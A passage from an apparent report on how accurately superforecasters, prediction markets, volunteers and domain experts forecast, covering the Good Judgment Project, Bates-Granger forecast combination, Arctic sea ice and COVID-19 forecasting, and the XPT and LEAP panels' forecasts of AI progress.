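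It also matters who the forecasters are. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler of Good Judgment Inc. write in *Comparing superforecasting and the intelligence community* that aggregation formulas have generally not improved superforecasters' accuracy by much. That makes sense if people in elite teams have already told each other what they know. The exponent therefore has to be estimated from settled questions of a similar kind, answered by similar people, and no such questions exist for AI in the 2030s.

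### The comparison with intelligence analysts

A famous claim from the Good Judgment Project is that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts who could see secret material. It goes back to a Washington Post column of 1 November 2013 by David Ignatius, who drew on an unnamed participant in the project. Ignatius wrote that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average analyst who "could read intercepts and other secret data". Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler do not know what data Ignatius saw.

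People who repeat the claim usually support it with a later study by Seth Goldstein, an IARPA programme manager, and colleagues. It covers 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. Fewer than a fifth of them had closed when Ignatius's column came out, so he can hardly have got the number from that study.

Goldstein and colleagues also compared the Good Judgment Project's forecasts with prices on an internal prediction market where intelligence analysts traded. The project's best formula combined the forecasts of thousands of ordinary volunteers and a few dozen superforecasters. The combined forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.15, 34.7% lower than the analysts' market at 0.23.

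*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review of this evidence by the research consultancy Arb, argues that much of the gap between the volunteers and the analysts probably came from the method used to combine forecasts. The Good Judgment Project's own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market, and the plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts. The volunteers did better only when a good formula combined their forecasts, and nobody has applied that formula to the analysts' forecasts. Goldstein and colleagues also picked the winning formula after the fact from about twenty, although several others came within 2% of it.

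The analysts also may not have been experts on what they forecast. Christian Ruhl, commenting on the review, pointed out that an analyst of the Horn of Africa might have been betting on the price of the rouble, perhaps as a break from work.

The critical review by technicalities and colleagues originally described Goldstein's result as a win for superforecasters, as a 2017 paper by members of the Good Judgment Project had done. A reader objected that the volunteers' side was a mixed pool, not just superforecasters. Good Judgment Inc. confirmed this and corrected its website, and technicalities and colleagues corrected their review.

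As a fallback, Good Judgment's staff point to the following year, when superforecasters had their own market and it did about as well as the winning formula on the same questions. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler suggest that if the formula beat the analysts in one year and the superforecasters matched the formula in the next, superforecasters would probably have beaten the analysts too. That may be right, but the second comparison included no analysts.

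Forecasts from volunteers without access to secret information, combined with a good formula, were more accurate on world events than a thinly traded market of people who had that access. This does not show that superforecasters predict better than specialists. Arb's reviewers found only one study comparing a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts. It was unpublished, and the forecasters did about 3% better. For AI, the reviewers thought it might be better to look for machine-learning professionals who enjoy forecasting, though they had only 40% confidence in that view.

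### A million settled forecasts

There were about 500 ACE questions. In 2026, researchers at Tel Aviv University published a far larger test in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, using about a million settled questions and contracts in twelve subject areas, with forecasts made from hours to years ahead. The questions and contracts came from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus (Tabarrok 2026, *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*). Overall, the forecasts were well calibrated.

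An earlier preprint, *The knowability of the future*, concluded that the future may be "statistically knowable earlier and more broadly than often assumed". The published version is more careful, warning against certainty about single events and pointing to systematic errors in some high-stakes areas. Blizovsky (2026), in *Study from Tel Aviv University*, reports that the forecasts were too high for military conflict, international relations and technology, and too low for elections.

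The bias on technology is the one that matters for AI. Mistakenly counting questions that settled early makes forecasts look too low, so it cannot explain why the technology forecasts look too high. But technology is a broad category that includes both gadgets that ship late and AI models that pass tests early. Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's biosecurity study expected AI to match virologists years later than it did. An official who lowered every AI forecast by a few points because of the Tel Aviv result could easily make some of them less accurate.

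A million forecasts can also be accurate on average while a small part of them contains large errors. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) measured the calibration of 353 million trades on 429,000 Kalshi and Polymarket contracts separately by subject, time to settlement and trade size. Le fitted a line to the log odds. If the line passes through zero, its slope is the exponent that would correct the price, so the slope shows where extremising would help.

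On Kalshi, political prices were too close to 50% at almost every distance from the event. Between two days and a month ahead, the slope was 1.83, so a contract trading at 70% should have been at about 83%. The same pattern appeared on Polymarket. Weather prices in the last two days were too extreme, with slopes of 0.69 to 0.97. When Le checked the results without assuming a straight line, a price of 75% corresponded to an 89% chance in politics and a 69% chance in weather. Extremising would therefore improve the political forecasts and worsen the short-range weather ones.

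Prices also erred more towards 50% the further away the event was. Across subjects, the average slope rose from 0.99 in the last hour before the event to 1.32 more than a month before it. This is not enough reason to extremise every long-range AI forecast (move it further from 50%), because Le's six Kalshi categories do not include AI, and 63% of the contracts were about sport or cryptocurrency. The model also did badly when Le used it to predict a category that was not in the data used to fit it. About half of the variation in slopes was statistical noise, because many of the trades were bets on the same few events.

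### How incentives distort the crowd

Averaging works because people make different mistakes, some of which cancel out. Less cancels out when forecasters copy each other. In the first year of the Good Judgment Project, one group worked alone but could see how everybody else had answered. Its members were more accurate than people who worked without that information, so copying helped individual accuracy, but it may still hurt the aggregate. If *n* forecasters make errors of similar size and each pair of errors has a correlation *r*, their average is only as accurate as that of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent people. With a hundred forecasters and a correlation of 0.25, that is about four people, and adding a thousand more forecasters would barely raise that number. If a platform shows the current community forecast before people answer, its number of forecasters is likely to overstate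 how much independent thinking went into the forecast.

Prizes can make forecasters dishonest even when the scoring rule rewards honesty, because a contestant may care more about winning than about their average score. Suppose a hundred people forecast five unrelated events, and all of them believe that each event has a 60% chance. If everyone says so, they tie, and each person has a 1% chance of winning the prize in a draw. If one person instead says 95% for all five, their expected Brier score is 0.36, much worse than the 0.24 they would expect from an honest forecast. But they finish first if at least four of the events happen, which has a 34% chance. If they win, a formula that weights people by their record will give that person's later forecasts the most weight. Contests with more questions reduce the problem, because luck evens out.

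Metaculus has a milder version of this flaw because it squares scores to divide prize money. The expected value of a squared score is the square of the expected score plus the variance. Taking risks raises the variance, so forecasters can increase their expected prize money by taking risks even if this slightly lowers their expected score. The Good Judgment Project paid everyone the same, but its leaderboards still showed the top 10% in each group, and a place on a leaderboard can be a surprisingly strong incentive.

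Another weakness of its scoring was that the daily scores encouraged forecasters to exaggerate the probability of events that could settle a question early, as technicalities and colleagues note, citing a 2021 paper by Nuño Sempere and Alex Lawsen. Hoga and Lehmann measured much the same exaggeration on Metaculus.

Competition also discourages forecasters from sharing their reasoning. When they compete for a fixed prize pool, a forecaster who posts a useful article helps rivals catch up. This is a problem for officials, who often need the reasons more than the number. The Good Judgment Project got around this problem by scoring teams as well as individuals. Members who commented more tended to be more accurate, although the correlations were only about 0.2. The Association for Psychological Science's summary, *Superforecasters*, reports that members of the elite teams were more likely than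 others to share news and question their teammates. Metaculus awards medals for comments to encourage forecasters to share their reasoning, but these matter less to a forecaster who wants a cash prize.

Real money attracts people who would rather change the outcome than predict it. *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) lists recent scandals on the big markets, including suspected insider trading on military operations, tampering with temperature readings and threats to journalists. Servan-Schreiber, who has worked with prediction markets for 25 years, argues that play money works as well as real money, and his experiment on American football found no significant difference between the two. Arb's reviewers cite another study in which real money did better outside sport. Tampering is a serious worry for AI forecasts because a few of a developer's employees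 may know a test result in advance or even decide whether to publish it.

The last problem is that forecasters choose which questions to answer. Participants in the Good Judgment Project answered an average of 48 of the 85 questions in the first year and 65 of the 114 in the second. Open platforms have far more questions, many of which attract hardly anyone. Half of the Kalshi contracts in Le's data had 47 trades or fewer. A question about which chatbot will top a ranking next month is fun and settles quickly, but predicting whether a safety test will still detect deception in two years is hard work, and the few people who try may all be friends of the person who wrote the question. A platform may display both forecasts the same way, so an official should check how many people answered, and how recently, before looking at the percentage.

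## When volunteers add information that experts lack

A volunteer forecast is useful to an official who already has an expert forecast if it contains an independent signal, meaning information that improves another source's forecast when added to it. The official can't tell whether it does from the two groups' track records alone. Volunteers who are usually less accurate than the experts may still notice things the experts miss, and a very accurate crowd may add nothing because it has read the same papers as the experts and reached the same answer.

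### Combining two imperfect forecasts

In *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969), J. M. Bates and Clive Granger worked out how to weight two forecasts of the same number. They had noticed that a plain average of two forecasts of airline traffic had smaller errors than either alone.

Suppose that experts and a crowd both forecast scores on AI benchmarks. The experts' typical error, s₁, is 10 percentage points and the crowd's, s₂, is 15. (The typical error here is the square root of the average squared error.) The error correlation, r, is the degree to which the two groups err in the same direction on the same questions. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. If the crowd gets a weight of w and the experts get the rest, the average squared error of the combined forecast is:

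(1 − w)²s₁² + w²s₂² + 2w(1 − w)r·s₁s₂

The third term is small when the correlation is low, because many of the errors then cancel out. The weight that makes the whole expression as small as possible is:

w = (s₁² − r·s₁s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁s₂)

With a correlation of 0.2, this is (100 − 30)/(100 + 225 − 60), or 26%. The combined forecast has a typical error of about 9.0 points, so the crowd removes a tenth of the experts' error despite being much less accurate than they are. The benefit shrinks as the correlation rises:

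| Error correlation | Crowd's best weight | Typical error with that weight | Typical error of a plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 8.3 | 9.0 |
| 0.2 | 26% | 9.0 | 9.8 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 9.8 | 10.9 |
| 0.67 | 0% | 10.0 | 11.5 |

The crowd's weight reaches zero when r equals s₁/s₂, which is 0.67 in this example. Above that point the weight is negative, so the combined forecast would move away from the crowd's. A more accurate crowd can therefore add less if its errors are more correlated with the experts'. For example, a crowd with a typical error of 12.5 points instead of 15 would add nothing if that correlation were 0.8.

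The last column of the table shows the risk of simply averaging the two forecasts. At a correlation of 0.2, the average is still more accurate than the experts' forecast, but at 0.5 the official would do better to use the experts' forecast alone.

The formula assumes that each group's errors average out to zero over many questions. If both groups forecast scores that are 20 points too low on average, any weighted average of their forecasts will be too. The correlation between the groups' errors doesn't show this bias, because it is calculated after subtracting each group's average error. An official can correct a steady bias found in past forecasts, but not one that first appears on the current question.

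### Estimating the weight from past forecasts

Nobody knows the error correlation in advance. An encompassing test estimates the crowd's weight from settled questions that both groups answered. The analyst fits this line to the data:

outcome − expert forecast = a + w × (crowd forecast − expert forecast) + remaining error

The left-hand side is the experts' error, and the bracket on the right is the gap between the two groups' forecasts. If w is 0.26 and the crowd's forecast is 10 points above the experts', the outcome will on average be 2.6 points higher than if the groups had agreed. If w is zero, the gap doesn't help predict the experts' error, and statisticians say the expert forecast "encompasses" the crowd's. The constant a accounts for any steady bias. With enough data, the fitted w matches the weight from Bates and Granger's formula.

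With the figures in the example, the standard error of w is about 0.55 divided by the square root of the number of questions. After eight questions it is 0.20, which makes a true weight of 0.26 hard to tell from zero. An analyst would need about 35 unrelated questions for a good chance of detecting a weight that small. Economists have often found that with short records, a plain average does better than weights estimated from the data, because the estimates are so noisy.

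The test also works for probabilities, with outcomes counted as 1 or 0 as in a Brier score. Errors tend to be highly correlated on such questions, since a surprising event makes everyone wrong in the same direction. The crowd can still add an independent signal. When the two groups are almost equally accurate, s₁/s₂ is close to 1, and the crowd can get a substantial weight even at a correlation of 0.9.

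### Volunteers and scientists on Arctic ice

The Sea Ice Outlook is a good place to look for an independent signal, because scientists and members of the public forecast the same number every summer and learn the answer within months. Arctic researchers launched it in 2008, a year after the ice shrank to a record low. In June, July and August, anyone can submit an estimate, using any method, of the average extent of Arctic sea ice in September, meaning the area of ocean with at least 15% ice cover.

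Hamilton and Stroeve (2016), in *400 predictions*, analysed 484 entries from the first eight years, including 55 from the general public. They sorted the entries by method. Some entries came from physical models of the ice and ocean, and others from larger models that included the atmosphere. Most statistical entries used regressions on past data. The "heuristic" group included everything else, from individual extrapolations to informal polls within science organisations.

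Statistical methods and the models with an atmosphere did best, with typical errors 150,000 to 170,000 square kilometres smaller than those of heuristic entries. When Hamilton and Stroeve left out the public's entries, the advantage fell to between 100,000 and 130,000 square kilometres and was no longer statistically significant. This suggests that the public did worse than scientists who were also making informal guesses, although the analysis didn't compare the two groups directly.

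The public's entries may still have been useful. A group with larger errors can improve a combined forecast if its errors differ enough from those of the other forecasters, but Hamilton and Stroeve measured only the size of the errors. An encompassing test on the public's entries would have had only eight Septembers of data, too few to show that the entries helped even if they deserved a quarter of the weight.

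Accuracy depended more on the year than on the method. In 2011 the median July forecast was almost exactly right. In 2009, 2012, 2013 and 2014 it missed by half a million square kilometres or more, and the true figure fell outside the middle half of the forecasts. Hamilton and Stroeve call these easy and difficult years. In difficult years, unusual weather typically pushed the ice well away from its trend, and most contributors missed, whatever method they used. August forecasts, made with more data, were only slightly better than June ones, and the difference was not statistically significant.

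Over the eight years, the July median had a typical error of 432,000 square kilometres. Extending the long-term trend as a curve gave an error of 480,000, extending it as a straight line gave 503,000, and assuming that the ice would match last year's gave 555,000. The community beat all three, but its error was only 10% smaller than that of the curve, which an official could have fitted in a spreadsheet in a few minutes.

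Contributors also seem to have all relied too heavily on the previous September's ice, which explained 90% of the year-to-year variation in the July medians. The ice they were trying to predict explained only 5%. The habit continued in later years, even though one September's departure from the trend barely helps predict the next one's. Researchers have not found a satisfactory explanation for this habit. If everyone starts from last year's figure, their errors will be correlated and extra contributors will add little.

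### Two years when almost everyone was wrong

In September 2012, Arctic sea ice shrank to 3.6 million square kilometres, the lowest since satellite records began. Every June and July forecast had been too high. Sea Ice Outlook's 2012 *Post-Season Report* gives an average July forecast of 4.6 million, and the middle half of the forecasts fell within a range of only 0.5 million. If twenty groups had made independent, unbiased errors with that spread, their average would typically have missed by less than 0.1 million, but the actual average missed by 1.0 million. The close agreement between the forecasts was therefore a poor guide to their accuracy.

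A strong storm in August broke up much of the ice, which nobody could have foreseen in June. But the organisers blamed the miss only partly on bad luck. None of the contributors seemed to have fully allowed for how thin the ice had become, and the organisers concluded that the data should have supported a more extreme forecast. A contributor who gave thickness more weight could have added independent information.

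The next year, contributors expected another low. The average forecast was 4.1 million square kilometres in June and 4.0 million in July. According to Sea Ice Outlook's *Post-Season Report* for 2013, the observed September average was 5.35 million, and all but one of the June and July forecasts were too low. The summer had been cool, with low pressure over the central Arctic limiting the flow of heat from the south. No sensible weighting could have corrected an error that nearly all the forecasts shared.

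One contributor, Antoine Barthélemy of the Université catholique de Louvain, reported that his team's June estimate was already near the final figure. The team had used an established method, but with a model that no earlier contributor had tried. The estimate may have reflected independent information or been a lucky guess. No formula based on past performance would have given a newcomer's estimate much weight.

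In 2024, unlike in 2012, the forecasts' errors cancelled out. The *Arctic and Antarctic end-of-season report* (2024) from the Met Office, Britain's national weather service, notes that statistical and machine-learning forecasts tended to be too high and those from physical models too low. The median of all the forecasts was close to the actual extent.

The community's forecasts do not look much better over a longer period. *Forecast Skill of the Arctic Sea Ice Outlook 2008–2022* (2023) compares the median forecast with a simple formula that starts from the long-term trend and adds part of the ice's current departure from it. The June median was slightly more accurate than the formula, but the July and August medians were not. Combining the entries still helped, since the median was more accurate than the typical individual forecast.

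The same methods look far better when researchers test them on past years. Bushuk, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting September Arctic Sea Ice*, ran 34 models on the years 2001 to 2020, giving each model only the data available at the start of the month in which the forecast would have been made. The median prediction from 1 June had a correlation of 0.79 with the ice's actual departures from its trend, and the one from 1 September had a correlation of 0.99. Live forecasts have been less accurate than such tests led researchers to expect, probably in part because model builders already know what happened in the test years and can drop versions that get them wrong. The weights given to a crowd and a model should therefore be based on forecasts that both made in advance.

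### Fewer entries from the public

The Outlook is still running, but it has become much smaller and more professional. It received more than 100 entries over the summer of 2015. Bhatt's *Outlook Report* (2021) lists 36 forecasts for September 2021, four of them from the public, including one from Mihara Primary School. Sea Ice Outlook's *Outlook Report* (2023) lists 22 forecasts for September 2023 and two public contributors, Charles Simmons and Nico Sun. Nobody submitted a heuristic forecast after June of that year.

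By July 2025, Sun was the only public contributor among 22, according to *Sea Ice Outlook Monthly Report* (Bhatt, Meier and colleagues, 2025). The organisers had cut back their summer reports while they looked for funding, and published no report that August. The Met Office's *Briefing on Arctic and Antarctic sea ice* (2026) reports 18 entries in June 2026 and describes the contributors as scientific institutes.

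Sun's forecast for 2025 was 3.38 million square kilometres, the lowest of the 22 and low enough to break the 2012 record. The ice finished near the top of the main group of forecasts, according to the Met Office's *Arctic and Antarctic end-of-season report* (2025). Sun's forecast missed badly, but this was only one year, and two entries from professional groups had also predicted a record low. Sun, the last member of the public in the Outlook's July list, is also a co-author of the study of 34 models that Bushuk led, and was by then hard to tell from an expert. This is common among volunteers who stay with a subject for years, but it means that the Outlook now provides little evidence about what ordinary volunteers add.

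### Epidemics

Disease forecasting is a better place to look for an independent signal, because people can respond to news that a model doesn't use. A forecaster may know that schools are about to close, that a holiday has delayed the reporting of cases, or that a new variant is spreading abroad. Most epidemic forecasts also cover only the next few weeks, so researchers can compare many of them within a year.

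David Farrow and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built Epicast, a website that collected flu forecasts from volunteers and combined them. Volunteers saw the course of the current flu season and of earlier ones, then drew a curve for the weeks to come. Their 2017 paper, *A human judgment approach to epidemiological forecasting*, compared the combined forecasts with several statistical systems over two American flu seasons, 2014–15 and 2015–16. The combined human forecasts were often more accurate, especially for the next few weeks.

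That is impressive for people drawing lines on a screen, but it covers only two flu seasons. Forecasts for neighbouring weeks and regions also rise and fall together, so hundreds of scored forecasts may contain only a few independent tests. Comparing a crowd with a model shows which is more accurate, but not how much each could improve the other.

Nikos Bosse and colleagues ran a similar comparison during the COVID-19 pandemic, published in 2022 as *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*. A crowd of researchers and volunteers forecast cases and deaths one to four weeks ahead. Bosse and colleagues compared the crowd with an ensemble, a combined forecast from the models that research teams had submitted to a shared hub. They used a score that penalises both wide ranges and ranges that miss the outcome. Two weeks ahead, the crowd scored 11% better than the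 ensemble for cases but 26% worse for deaths.

A plausible reason for the difference is that deaths follow infections by several weeks, so a model can calculate many of them from cases already reported. Future cases depend more on what people and governments do next, which a person can guess at from the news. If so, the crowd's advantage depends on the kind of information a question requires, and officials should not give the crowd's forecasts the same weight on every question.

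The advantage also did not last when Bosse and colleagues repeated the exercise in Britain between May and August 2021. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* reports that the crowd did about as well as a European ensemble of models on both cases and deaths, though the ranking could change with how forecasts were scored. Self-described experts tended to be better calibrated than the other participants on cases, but not on deaths.

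*Chimeric forecasting*, a 2022 paper by Thomas McAndrew and colleagues, came closest to directly testing whether a crowd provides an independent signal. The team asked two crowds of generalists to forecast American COVID-19 cases and deaths two or three weeks ahead, then added their forecasts to an ensemble of computer models. The mixed ensemble was more accurate than the models alone on cases and about equally accurate on deaths. An official would want to see this result before paying for a crowd, because it shows what the crowd added to forecasts the official could already get. But the experiment covered only the United States from January to June 2021.

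### When experts and the public are wrong in the same direction

In April 2020, Gabriel Recchia, Alexandra Freeman and David Spiegelhalter surveyed 140 British experts, such as epidemiologists and statisticians, and 2,086 members of the public. They asked them to predict how many COVID-19 infections and deaths Britain would have by the end of the year, and what share of infected people would die in Britain and worldwide. They published the results in 2021 as *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*

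The experts were more accurate than the public, even when Recchia and colleagues compared them with only the quarter of lay respondents who scored highest on a numeracy test. Being good with numbers evidently didn't make up for knowing less about epidemics or following them less closely.

The experts were also far too confident. For each of four questions, respondents gave a range that was meant to have a 75% chance of containing the answer. A well-calibrated person's ranges would contain three of the four answers on average. The experts' ranges contained 1.8, and the public did worse.

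Combining the groups could not have fixed the forecast of deaths. The median expert expected about 30,000 deaths in Britain and the median member of the public about 25,000, but the actual number was about 75,000. Any weighted average of the two medians falls between them, so giving the public's any weight would have made the forecast worse. Both medians were too low, and the formula assumes that the groups have no such shared bias.

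The survey is weaker evidence about forecasting communities than about the public. Its lay respondents answered once, without the practice, feedback and regular revision that many members of a forecasting community get. The crowds that improved the forecasts of American cases were much more like the communities that now forecast AI.

### Applying this to AI

AI forecasters rely on the same information at least as much as ice forecasters do. If a crowd and a panel of experts are both extending the same chart, an official should expect little improvement from adding the crowd's forecasts to the panel's. Volunteers are more likely to know something the experts don't if they negotiate chip contracts, sit through committee hearings on an AI bill or use the latest models all day in a hospital. Their forecasts might deserve some weight on questions about their own work, even if they are mediocre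 forecasters overall.

Hamilton and Stroeve point out that many statistical models of sea ice rely on data from years when the Arctic was full of thick ice that had survived several summers. Thinner ice responds more strongly to the weather, so the old relationships may no longer hold. Similarly, an AI forecaster who learned how fast scores rose when developers mostly made models larger could go wrong once developers find another way to improve them. Experts and volunteers who learned from the same period may all miss the change.

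Ice forecasters have two advantages over AI forecasters: they get the same question every year, and they forecast a fairly stable quantity. The Met Office's September ice figure stayed between 3.99 and 5.68 million square kilometres from 2007 to 2025, with almost no trend. An AI benchmark can go from nearly impossible to nearly solved in a couple of years, after which the organisers replace it and the forecasters' record on it ends. Even the ice record isn't perfectly stable, because the American satellite instrument behind it stopped supplying data in July 2025 and the data centre had to switch to another.

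An AI company may already know the benchmark scores it will publish next spring, whereas nobody can know the extent of September's sea ice in advance. Volunteers can't match that inside knowledge on questions about the company's next release. They have a better chance on questions that depend less on the company's plans, such as whether a legislature will pass a law or how quickly hospitals will adopt a tool. They may also help where a company's financial interests bias what its staff are willing to predict in public, provided the volunteers don't base their expectations on the company's announcements.

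To measure what volunteers add to expert forecasts of AI, researchers need both groups to answer the same questions at the same time, before anyone knows the results. LEAP and the XPT both put shared questions to experts and superforecasters, so researchers can run an encompassing test as those questions resolve. The number of resolved questions will make the evidence look stronger than it is. If one new model unexpectedly raises scores on five benchmarks, the experts and the crowd will probably be wrong about all five for the same reason, so an analyst should treat the five results as closer to one test than five.

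## How superforecasters, AI experts and the public predicted AI progress

Since 2022, researchers have asked superforecasters, domain experts and members of the public the same questions about AI. The organisers recruit these people, so they are not typical volunteers, but their answers are the most direct evidence of whether forecasting skill or knowledge of AI matters more. On most of the AI questions settled so far, all groups underestimated progress.

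### The jump in mathematics scores

The first large forecasting error came in a contest with no separate expert group. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. The forecasters predicted the best score any AI model would have on each of four tests at the end of June in each of the next four years. One test was MATH, a set of mathematics contest problems that Steinhardt's research group had released. The best model at the time could solve 6.9% of them.

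*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that forecasters expected the best model to score 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, by June 2022. The actual score was 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level, they expected 57.1% and the best model got 68%. Both results were far above the range forecasters had considered likely. However, models improved somewhat more slowly than expected at recognising images that had been altered to fool them.

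The MATH error was so large partly by chance. The 50.3% came from Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematics, and its developers published the score on the day the question closed. If they had published a day later, the best score at closing would still have been about 7%, and the same forecast would have been too high. Even so, forecasters who thought a large jump was plausible would have given it more probability.

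Hypermind's software limited how wide a range forecasters could enter, which may explain part of the miss on MMLU but doesn't explain the one on MATH. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought the MATH result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt also paid the Samotsvety team about $2,500 for a separate forecast without the limit. Minerva's 2022 score was around the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

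Steinhardt suspected that most AI researchers would have done even worse. Before the results came in, Steinhardt had thought Hypermind's forecasts for MATH too bold, and at least one person had told the group that its test was pointless because models were so far from solving it. But these were informal opinions, and the experts looked better a year later, when Steinhardt could judge them on formal forecasts with a small reward for accuracy. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) ranked the Metaculus community about level with Steinhardt's own forecasts, followed by AI experts, superforecasters and Hypermind.

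That ranking rests on only two tests. The experts and superforecasters, who took part in the XPT, had also made forecasts for 2024. Because 2024 had not yet arrived, Steinhardt compared those forecasts with Metaculus' latest forecast instead of a real score. The results are now available.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts in AI and other fields. Participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

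By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. For four AI questions, the Forecasting Research Institute reports how much probability each group had given to what happened. These questions covered MATH, MMLU, QuALITY (a test of reading long texts), and the year AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

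| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of these outcomes at least twice the probability that the superforecasters did, but still put each below 50%.

Part of the gap may come from what people had read. In the first stage, the superforecasters put the 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 at 55%, barely above the score Minerva had just reached. Steinhardt concluded that they had missed the news or had run out of time to take it into account. They raised their forecasts later in the tournament. The experts may have done better at first simply because they had heard about Minerva. That is a real advantage of working in a field, but a superforecaster can catch up with an hour's reading.

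Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate across all subjects. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the difference was not statistically significant. The experts' lead on AI disappears in the overall result partly because superforecasters were more accurate on other questions, such as those on climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters also expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million.

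The experts therefore predicted faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, and were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Optimism about their own fields could explain both results, so the results don't show that the experts understood those fields better than the superforecasters did.

Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the difference between the middle of a group and its bottom 3%. Combining the participants' forecasts by taking their median also improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual's forecasts.

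The forecasters did less well against two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the recent rate of change. Individual participants beat neither. The median forecast may have been slightly better than assuming no change, but it did not beat the trend. The institute explains that many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits both formulas. This result covers all 38 questions, so it doesn't show that a trend line would have predicted the AI scores. No reasonable line through the MATH scores available in the summer of 2021 would have reached 50% a year later.

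More XPT questions will resolve in 2030, including one on whether Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

### What the LEAP panel expected

LEAP asks new questions every month, so it can show whether forecasters learn from their mistakes. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, chosen because they are the sort of people policymakers would consult. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had responses from 277 of these experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Of the experts who responded, 97 were researchers at policy think tanks, 63 were computer scientists, 60 were economists and 57 worked in industry. An "AI expert" in LEAP's results is therefore more likely to work on policy than to build models, although Murphy and colleagues found no systematic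 differences between the kinds of expert.

For most quantities, panellists give a median and a range, and they explain their reasoning. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, which ran in the summer and autumn of 2025. Nearly half of the superforecasters' explanations were longer than 100 words, compared with a quarter of the experts'.

The median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, while the median member of the public expected 10%. The median expert also expected AI to use 7% of the country's electricity that year. On FrontierMath, whose problems might take a doctoral student several days, the median expert predicted a score of 75% by 2030 and the median member of the public predicted 50%. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts but expected slightly less progress. All three groups expected much slower progress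 than the leaders of the big AI companies were predicting.

Individual forecasts differed widely from these medians. A quarter of the experts thought AI-discovered drugs would bring in most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected them to bring in less than 10%. Murphy and colleagues calculated that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

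The background information organisers provide can also affect the answers. For the question on working hours, they gave a starting figure of 2%, based on an early version of a study. The later version suggests about 4.1%. Someone who answered 18% thought they were predicting a ninefold increase, when it was closer to a fourfold one.

LEAP repeated one of its first questions in its eighth survey, from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Panellists had to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, as a "technology of the decade", electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of people who took part both times:

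| Group | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters shifted their forecasts about twice as far as the experts did and closed about half of the gap between the two groups. This fits their record in geopolitics, where frequent updating was the strongest behavioural predictor of accuracy. But nobody can check until 2040 whether they shifted in the right direction. Three-quarters of the participants also finished within one level of their first answer.

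Respondents to the same survey forecast when most LEAP panellists would agree that AGI exists, defined as an affordable system that does almost all desk-based work better than 90% of professionals. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. The superforecasters' date was 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. An expert with exactly the median views would therefore see a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and would reach even odds only in the late 2050s.

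### Forecasts that events have overtaken

Several of LEAP's near-term forecasts were soon out of date. The table's FrontierMath and revenue outcomes come from *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

| Question | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | Experts 14% | At least 33%, soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
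| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of difficult programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert did not expect a score of 33% until the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached it almost immediately. A reader of the report pointed out that the gain looks less dramatic as a number of problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of only 15, while the previous best models had each solved one and together had solved three. But Todd reports a score of 53% by the end of 2025, so the small number of problems can't explain the whole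 forecasting error.

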